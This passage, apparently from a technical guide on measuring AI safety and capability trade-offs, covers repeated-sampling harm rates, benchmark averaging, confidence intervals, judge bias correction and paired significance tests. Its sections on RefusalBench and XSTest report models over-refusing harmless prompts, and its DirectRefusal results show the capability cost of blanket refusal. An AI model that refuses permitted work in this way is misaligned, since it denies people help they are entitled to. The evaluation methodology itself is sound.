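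In practice, p is unknown. Suppose the evaluator collects n answers to a prompt and c of them are harmful. The share of all sets of k answers drawn from these n that include at least one harmful answer is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of 20 answers is harmful, half of all sets of ten include it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating a request matters. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

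| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking also changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. The higher temperature and mistakes by the judge may each explain some of the increase between the columns. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of requests at least once, even if every answer were safe. Olmo's figure of 17.9 percent suggests that such mistakes were rarer, at least on its answers.

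A few samples per prompt would miss most of this risk. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), several models showed no failures on a large majority of prompts when sampled three times per prompt at temperature 0. Samples at that temperature are nearly identical, so taking three reveals little more than taking one.

The average harmful rate is the better safety score for ordinary use, while the any-of-k rate suits a product whose users can retry freely. An evaluator who plots the any-of-k rate should use the same k for every variant and print it on the axis. Researchers call the same formula pass@k when they apply it to correct answers, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). Increasing k can only raise pass@k and can only lower a safety score based on the any-of-k rate, so a change in k could look like a trade-off on a plot that used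 both.

### From questions to a benchmark score

A benchmark score is normally the unweighted average of its question scores, but some questions can drop out unnoticed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a test in which the judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions for every model, whatever the answer. The software averaged the other four, and the original report did not mention the gap. If a judge instead refused mainly when an answer was dangerous, leaving those answers out would raise the safety scores of the worst variants. Evaluators should count the judge's refusals separately from the model's and report the number of scored questions beside each average.

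An average can also hide a category of harm that a variant handles badly. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories with 100 prompts each. One variant gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts in nine categories and 30 percent in the tenth, for an overall rate of 3.9 percent. Another has a rate of 4 percent in every category. The first variant gets a slightly higher safety score despite its 30 percent rate in one category. Giving each category equal weight makes no difference, because the categories are already the same size.

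Real results can be uneven in this way. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found high rates of unsafe responses in categories such as gender, health and political misinformation.

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, handles this by giving each system an overall grade, based on all its responses, and a separate grade for each hazard. Most grades depend on how the system's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference system. A rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate earns "Good", and a rate of 3 times or more earns "Poor". If the reference rate were 3 percent in every category, the uneven variant above would be "Good" overall and "Poor" in its tenth category.

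On a trade-off curve, the evaluator can plot each variant's overall safety score and list its worst category beside it. The worst category is noisy, though, because even if a variant has the same true rate in ten small categories, one of them will look bad by chance.

Harmless prompts should stay out of this average, because a refusal rate that combines harmful and harmless prompts measures safety poorly. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and compared their overall refusal rates with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on prompts that should be refused minus the rate on prompts that shouldn't. Kimi K2.6 refused most often overall, but its J was close to zero, so it barely distinguished the two kinds. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

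### Macro and pooled averages

The last step combines several benchmarks into one score for the axis. If a variant gets c_b of the n_b questions in benchmark b right, and there are B benchmarks, the two usual averages are

macro average = (1/B) × Σ (c_b / n_b)

pooled average = Σ c_b / Σ n_b

The macro average is the expected score on a benchmark picked at random from the set, and the pooled average is the expected score on a question picked at random from all the benchmarks combined. The two are equal when every benchmark has the same number of questions or when the variant has the same accuracy on every benchmark.

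*Safety Tax*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), shows how much the choice can matter. The team trained copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen 32B Instruct, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes through the data). One copy was trained on SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning before refusing a harmful request. The other was trained on DirectRefusal, whose examples all contain the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

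Huang and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 unseen harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and used a moderation model to judge the answers. They reported the percentage of harmful answers, and the safety score below is 100 minus that percentage. They tested understanding with AIME24, GPQA and MATH500 (a set of competition mathematics problems).

| Variant | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Macro average | Safety score |
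|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 83.3 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 39.6 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 69.2 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 99.2 |

With s1.1-32B as the reference, SafeChain has a safety tax of 7.1 points and DirectRefusal 30.9 points. DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test, but the model then scored lower on all three understanding tests than the Qwen model it came from. The SafeChain paper had reported reasoning gains on some benchmarks, whereas Huang and colleagues found that SafeChain lowered scores on all three understanding tests.

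The team also tested two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by just 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's reasoning. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points without making the model any safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

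Huang and colleagues published only macro averages, but their percentages are enough to work out pooled ones. They followed *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) in choosing benchmarks, and that paper lists 30 questions for AIME24, 198 for GPQA and 500 for MATH500. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of correct answers at these sizes. For example, 58.59 percent on GPQA is 116 out of 198. s1.1-32B got 586 of the 728 questions right before safety training, 548 after SafeChain and 318 after DirectRefusal. The pooled row below is calculated from these counts and does not appear in Huang and colleagues' paper.

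| Average | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal | SafeChain tax | DirectRefusal tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 63.4 | 56.3 | 32.5 | 7.1 | 30.9 |
| Pooled | 80.5 | 75.3 | 43.7 | 5.2 | 36.8 |

Compared with the macro average, pooling the questions lowers the SafeChain tax by about 2 points and raises the DirectRefusal tax by about 6. The macro average gives each of the three benchmarks a third of the weight, while pooling gives MATH500 69 percent and AIME24 only 4 percent. MATH500 is the benchmark where SafeChain lowered the score least, by 4.2 points, and where DirectRefusal lowered it most, by 42.8.

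The macro average depends heavily on a few AIME24 questions. Each AIME24 question moves it by 1.1 points, compared with 0.07 for a MATH500 question. After SafeChain, the model got three fewer AIME24 questions right, which accounts for 3.3 of the 7.1 points of tax. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a loss of three questions is more than chance.

For most trade-off curves, the macro average is the better main score, because a benchmark's size has little to do with its importance. AIME24 has 30 questions because the competition has 30, and MATH500 has 500 because researchers at OpenAI picked a sample of that size. But a macro average needs several answers to each question on the small benchmarks, and even then those benchmarks contribute only a few questions.

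The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the evaluator groups the tests. Two of the three benchmarks here are mathematics tests, so mathematics makes up two thirds of the macro average. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) avoids this imbalance by averaging within each category and then across categories. Averaging AIME24 and MATH500 first, then the result with GPQA, leaves the SafeChain tax at 7.1 points and lowers the DirectRefusal tax to 29.0. A benchmark that reports several versions of its score needs similar treatment. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages those versions first, so that each benchmark counts once.

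Pooling works differently for scores that are not simple shares of correct answers. For F1, the evaluator has to add up the correct detections, false alarms and misses across all the benchmarks and calculate F1 once from the totals. *RePolicy* (2026) reports this pooled F1 as a secondary figure for six safety benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 examples each. Its main score is the equal-weight average.

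### Correcting for guessing

Benchmarks also differ in how many points a model can get by guessing. *FactoryBench* (2026) points out that a score of 0.5 shows nothing when guessing earns 0.5, but shows some ability when guessing earns 0.25. The usual correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

corrected score = (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the same correction for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

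The correction makes losses on multiple-choice tests larger. On GPQA, where chance is 25 percent, each point lost becomes 1.33 points. Guessing adds almost nothing to scores on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, or on most MATH500 problems. Correcting only the GPQA scores from *Safety Tax* raises the SafeChain tax from 7.1 to 7.9 points and the DirectRefusal tax from 30.9 to 33.5.

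The evaluator needs the right chance level for each question. The leaderboard's scoring was based on ten options for every question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A user of the site, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17 percent of the questions have only three to nine options. Guessing therefore earns between 10.2 and 14 percent, not 10. *MuseBench* (2026) avoids the problem by correcting each question according to its own number of options. A good check is to run a simple program with no language model through the whole procedure, because its corrected score should be close to zero. In *FactoryBench*, such a program scored 6.2 percent on one level of the test, which exposed a question type with too generous a margin for error.

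If a refusal counts as wrong, a refused four-option question gets a corrected score of −0.33, while a random guess averages 0. A variant that refuses many exam questions can therefore score below zero.

### Fixing the weights in advance

The recalculations above give a SafeChain tax of 5.2 to 7.9 points and a DirectRefusal tax of 29.0 to 36.8, all from the same answers. Someone who saw the results first could pick the average that suited their argument. To prevent this, before testing the first variant, the evaluator should write down the benchmarks, their weights, the number of answers per question, the treatment of missing answers and any correction for guessing.

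Weights can also change which model ranks first. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) showed this in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using published accuracies for 16 image models on 19 tasks. When they rescaled each task's scores to a common range, the top two models swapped places, although their plain averages were already too close to separate. Another model ranked sixth on the plain average, with 60.4 percent against the leader's 68.0, but came first when most of the weight went to tasks about the structure of an image, such as judging an object's orientation.

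Averaging each model's rank across tasks, instead of its score, moved the same model from sixth to third. Ranks avoid the problem of different scales, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores, so an evaluator cannot calculate an alignment tax from them.

If one variant beats another on every benchmark, it also has the higher average under any positive weights, so the choice of weights cannot change their order. In *Safety Tax*, the four models rank in the same order on all three understanding tests and in the reverse order on the safety scores. All four are therefore on the Pareto front whatever the weights, and the weights affect only the size of the tax. When the variants rank differently on different benchmarks, the evaluator can redraw the curve with a few other reasonable weightings and report which variants stay on the front.

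## Putting uncertainty on each score

Suppose a variant handles 316 of 400 risky prompts safely, which gives it a safety score of 79 percent. On another 400 prompts of the same kind, it would probably score slightly higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical size of that chance error. When each prompt scores 0 or 1, and p is the share of 1s among n prompts,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

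The standard error here is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 400) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 75 to 83 percent. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95 percent of these intervals would contain the true score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

Some question scores are fractions, such as word-overlap scores or averages of several answers. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. For a macro average of B benchmarks, it is

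standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_B²) / B

s1.1-32B, the reasoning model from the previous section's safety tax calculation, got 12 of 30 questions right on AIME24, 116 of 198 on GPQA and 458 of 500 on MATH500. The respective standard errors are 8.9, 3.5 and 1.2 points. Its macro average of 63.4 therefore has a standard error of 3.2 points, and 85 percent of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from AIME24. The pooled average of 80.5 has a standard error of 1.3 points.

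### Scores at or near 100 percent

If a variant has no failures on 200 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if a harmful answer were impossible. It is better to report an upper bound on the failure rate. A variant that fails on a share f of prompts passes all 200 with probability (1 − f)^200, which drops to 5 percent when f is about 1.5 percent, so that is the 95 percent upper bound. With no failures on n prompts, the bound is about 3/n.

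Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts without a failure, so AdvBench is large enough for that but far too small for rare harms. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 77 percent as likely at a true failure rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. The calculation requires roughly independent prompts and covers only failures that the judge detects.

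The usual interval is unreliable on small tests even when the score isn't perfect. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

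[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 316 of 400 | 75.0 to 83.0 | 74.7 to 82.7 |
| 12 of 30 | 22.5 to 57.5 | 24.6 to 57.7 |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 |
| 200 of 200 | 100 to 100 | 98.1 to 100 |

In the last row, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.9 percent. This is slightly more than the 1.5 percent above, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. With 400 prompts and a middling score, the choice of method hardly matters. But safety scores are often close to 100 percent, so Wilson is the safer default. *evalci*, a free software library by Chandrahas (2026), calculates the Wilson interval from a table with one row per question.

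### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas require independent questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Safety tests can have the same problem when they include several wordings of one request. If the 400 prompts above were 100 requests in four wordings each, and the variant always treated the four wordings alike, the evaluator would have only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.1 points instead of 2.0.

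Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such tests. Writing s_ic for the score on question i in group c, and s̄ for the average score, the formula is

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

For every pair of questions within a group, the added term includes the product of the two scores' deviations from the average. If both scores in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel out when the scores are unrelated.

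Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
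|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has fewer than half as many questions as DROP but is more informative by this measure. The clustering correction needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered intervals were too narrow on small tests.

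### How much repeated answers help

Collecting several answers to each question also reduces the standard error, up to a point. Miller separates the variance of a score into differences in difficulty between questions and randomness in the answers to any one question. With K answers per question,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average answer variance / K) / n

Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, averaging K answers multiplies the variance of the overall score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Unlimited repeats would therefore reduce the variance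 as much as tripling the number of questions. On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, an evaluator can reach that limit without repeated sampling by scoring each question with the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

Safety prompts are rarely spread so evenly. If a variant always refuses most prompts and always complies with the rest, repeats don't reduce the standard error. Other prompts are borderline, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one answer per prompt misclassified 7.6 percent of prompts. It recommends acknowledging an error rate of about 8 percent when evaluators can collect only one answer per prompt. But that rate applies to individual prompts. Over hundreds of prompts, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, and √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes the randomness of single answers.

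### These questions, or questions like them

The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

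The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is the randomness in the answers, which enough repeats can remove. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because of which questions the benchmark happened to include. The table assumes that question difficulty is evenly spread, as in Miller, and that the test has 198 questions, like GPQA-Diamond.

| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
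|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Two variants can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is usually the right target for both axes of a trade-off curve, because people will ask a deployed model questions that aren't among the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and make harmful requests that aren't in the safety benchmark.

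Published intervals often cover only the narrower quantity without making that clear. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, the official intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) added the variation between tasks and between the software set-ups that run the models, and the intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

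Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that AI evaluators seldom use. A mixed model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The team applied it to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions about the data, but it provides ways to check some of them.

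Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. In an example from NIST's summary, *New Report*, a set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The language models answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Repeated answers would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the fallacies, while extra questions would help more on the tables. Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty, which can help identify odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

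### More judges for safety, more questions for understanding

Safety scores have another source of error in the judge and its instructions. Messing models each verdict as an overall average plus separate effects for the item (a prompt and the response to it), the wording of the instructions, the temperature and the judge. The model also includes effects for pairs of these, such as one judge being unusually strict about one item, and random error. With N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats,

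variance of the average = item/N + wording/V + judge/M + item-by-wording/(N·V) + item-by-judge/(N·M) + wording-by-judge/(V·M) + leftover/(N·V·M) + repeat/(N·V·M·R)

Each name stands for the variance from that source. The full version has two more terms, for how temperature interacts with items and with wordings. Increasing a count in the design reduces only the terms divided by that count, so adding items has no effect on judge/M.

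To estimate the terms for safety, Messing collected responses from four models to 36 AILuminate prompts and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items. Three judges scored every item. About 94 percent of their verdicts were "safe", and they disagreed mostly on borderline cases. For understanding, Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions and marked the answers with the answer key instead of a judge.

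| Source of variance in the average | AILuminate safety items | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between judges overall | 43.8% | no judge |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% | no judge |
| Judges reacting differently to wording | 12.4% | no judge |
| Differences between questions or items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | under 5% | 7.7% |

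Judges account for 73 percent of the variance on the safety axis, and questions for 80 percent on the understanding axis. An evaluator with money left over should therefore spend it on more judges for safety and more questions for understanding. Even with unlimited safety items, at least 56 percent of the variance would remain (the 43.8 and 12.4 percent in the table), so the standard error would fall by at most a quarter.

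Messing then projected the standard error of other designs. Using three judges and three wordings on the same 141 items, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduce the error by only another 5 percent. An evaluator with a fixed budget could reduce the standard error by 9 percent by using fewer items and more judges.

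On MMLU, wording mattered little as long as every version asked for the same answer format. Accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings, and wording explained 2.7 percent of the variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 percent. Messing excluded that version because it changed the task.

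The safety percentages are rough because they come from only three judges and 36 AILuminate prompts. Dropping any one judge left the judges' share between 68 and 83 percent, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on a single judge. The shares apply to Messing's panel, not to AILuminate's current grades, because MLCommons switched to one purpose-trained evaluator in version 1.2.

Some judge error matters less in a sweep than these figures suggest. If the same strict judge scores every variant, all the safety scores fall together, so the curve shifts but keeps roughly the same shape. But a judge can also be strict with one variant and lenient with another, which Messing's model does not include.

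### Correcting a biased judge

Averaging over more judges reduces noise, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of safe ones. If h is the true harmful rate, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate,

flagged rate = c × h + f × (1 − h)

A variant with a true harmful rate of 5 percent appears to have a rate of 7.4 percent, and one with a true rate of 20 percent appears to have 20.4 percent. The judge overstates both rates but shrinks the gap between them from 15 points to 13. More prompts would only make the wrong figures more precise. Solving the equation for h gives the correction:

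h = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI judges. The evaluator estimates c and f by having people label a sample of the answers, and the corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in both:

standard error = √( flagged × (1 − flagged)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m_safe + h² × c(1 − c)/m_harmful ) / (c − f)

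Here m_safe and m_harmful are the numbers of safe and harmful answers in the human-labelled sample. Suppose the flagged rate of 7.4 percent came from 400 prompts, and people labelled 200 safe answers and 100 harmful ones. The standard error is 1.3 points for the raw rate and 2.0 points for the corrected rate. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about f, because most answers are safe and a small error in f applies to all of them. Uncertainty about c adds almost nothing, so this evaluator should have labelled more safe answers and fewer harmful ones. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for choosing the split after a small pilot.

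Judges in published work can be much more biased than the one in this example. *SARSteer* (2025), a safety method for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge agreed with the labels on 90.8 percent of the answers, but it flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. With those error rates, a variant that gave harmful answers 5 percent of the time would appear to do so 18 percent of the time.

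The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak, because c − f is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against using one model's error rates to correct another's. On MMLU-Pro biology questions, the equivalent of c − f, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the worse of the two subjects Fiedler studied, a shared correction could put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

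This is a danger in a safety sweep because safety training changes how a model writes. Suppose the variant with the 5 percent rate now discusses the dangers at length when it refuses, and the judge wrongly flags 8 percent of its safe answers instead of 3. Its flagged rate would be 12.1 percent, and correcting with the old value of f would give 10.5 percent, more than twice the true rate. People should label answers from several points along the sweep, including both ends, before the evaluator applies one correction to every point.

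### Variation between training runs

All the methods so far measure one finished model, so they cannot show how scores vary between training runs, however many times a developer repeats the tests. Training again with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, produces a slightly different model with different scores.

Repeating the same training run can change scores substantially on both axes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports results for each set-up trained with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73 or 82 percent of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) repeated a training run for a model that reasons in Greek and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent across the three runs. They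 had already built five new training datasets to fix what looked like a data problem, and then found that every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than this spread.

Over-refusal may be even less stable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for harmful answers and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest.

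With five runs, the 95 percent interval for the average is the mean plus or minus 2.776 × SD/√5, where SD is the standard deviation of the five scores. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses this formula. The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With three runs, the multiplier rises to 4.303, so the interval for the Greek model is 73.8 ± 10.9 points, which is too wide to measure the average precisely, although three runs are enough to reveal a problem.

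That interval covers variation between runs on a fixed set of questions. To include the choice of questions as well, an evaluator with S runs can combine the two sources:

total standard error = √( SD²/S + SE² )

Here SE is the standard error from the questions. With five runs, an SD of 3 points, and the 2.0-point SE from the start of this section, the total is 2.4 points. This is slightly too high because both terms include the randomness in individual answers.

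Training every variant five times takes a lot of compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for an indicator that requires less. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks that varied most between these runs also varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy stayed within a 1.7-point range over the final 30 checkpoints. An evaluator can therefore use late checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks without extra training. But these were pretraining runs, and neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history, so their spread can't replace repeating the safety training. In the Greek experiment, one run in three ended far below the others, and late checkpoints from a good run might not have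 shown that this could happen.

Whether to include variation between training runs depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint can leave it out, because users will get only that checkpoint. A researcher who says that a higher penalty weight makes models safer is making a claim about the setting, so needs several training runs at each value.

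## Testing whether one variant beats another

Readers of a trade-off curve often miss real differences between two variants because they judge by whether the error bars overlap. Suppose two variants score 70 and 65 percent on 1,000 questions each. Their 95 percent intervals, 67.2 to 72.8 and 62.0 to 68.0, overlap. But the standard error of the difference between two separate samples is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which here is 2.1 points. The 95 percent interval for the 5-point gap is therefore 0.9 to 9.1, which excludes zero.

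The check fails because chance rarely pushes one score to the top of its interval and the other to the bottom at the same time. If both scores have the same standard error, the bars stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but a proper test requires only 2.8. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error among many misreadings. In its example, intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, although the p-value for the difference is 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

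### Comparing scores question by question

Variants in a sweep answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the two scores on each question before averaging. If d_i is the difference on question i and d̄ is the average difference over n questions,

paired standard error = √( Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n − 1) ) / √n

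The subtraction cancels out the difficulty that the two variants share. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra questions or answers. If the questions come in groups, the clustered formula from the previous section also applies to the differences.

When every answer is right or wrong, only the questions on which the variants disagree affect the result. Take a reference model that scores 70 percent on 1,000 questions and a safety-trained variant that scores 68 percent:

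| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 650 | 50 |
| Reference wrong | 30 | 270 |

The tax is (50 − 30)/1,000, or 2 points. Its paired standard error is 0.9 points and its 95 percent interval is 0.3 to 3.7. Without pairing, the interval would be −2.1 to 6.1, and the evaluator could not tell whether there was a tax.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this test, based on one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the evaluator calculates the probability of getting 50 or more heads in 80 tosses, which is just under 2 percent.

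Kübler and colleagues wanted to know whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also makes it less accurate, a problem close to measuring a small alignment tax. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. They calculate that in typical cases, where accuracy is near 50 percent and the two models disagree on about 10 percent of questions, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

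A significant result does not show what caused the difference. In the same experiments, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model lost 39 points, but it lost far fewer when the team ran it with different software, which suggests a bug in the original software.

### Two kinds of noise in a difference

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Like Miller, Wang splits the variance into two parts. Wang calls the part from randomness in the answers "prediction noise" and the part from the choice of questions "data noise".

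Pairing reduces data noise, because similar models do poorly on the same questions, but it doesn't reduce prediction noise, because each model's answers are sampled independently. The noise left after pairing was therefore mainly prediction noise in most of the comparisons. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part.

The total was also easy to predict. For models with similar accuracy p, Wang found that

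variance of (A − B) ≈ variance of A = p(1 − p)

The variance of the difference would be 2p(1 − p) if the two samples were independent, so pairing roughly halves it. With pairing, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n).

Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which both language models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and u is close to 0 or 1 for most questions. The difference between their scores on one question has variance 2u(1 − u). If u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is U-shaped, this variance averages exactly p(1 − p) over questions.

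HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, shows how much an evaluator can gain by combining pairing with repeated answers. The last column gives the accuracy gap needed for a p-value below 0.05 when two models score about 50 percent.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
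| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the required gap from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps much more after pairing because most of the remaining noise is then prediction noise.

One exception to the rule is that models scoring near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU behave more like independent samples. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so an evaluator should check the rule before using it for safety scores. The rule may also overstate the noise between closely related models. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, its correctness changed on only 1.3 percent of questions, and compressing the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changed its correctness on 12.6 percent. These low figures depend on decoding without deliberate randomness. At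 a temperature of 0.3, the unmodified model's correctness changed on about 20 percent of MMLU-Pro questions each time.

### How many questions a test needs

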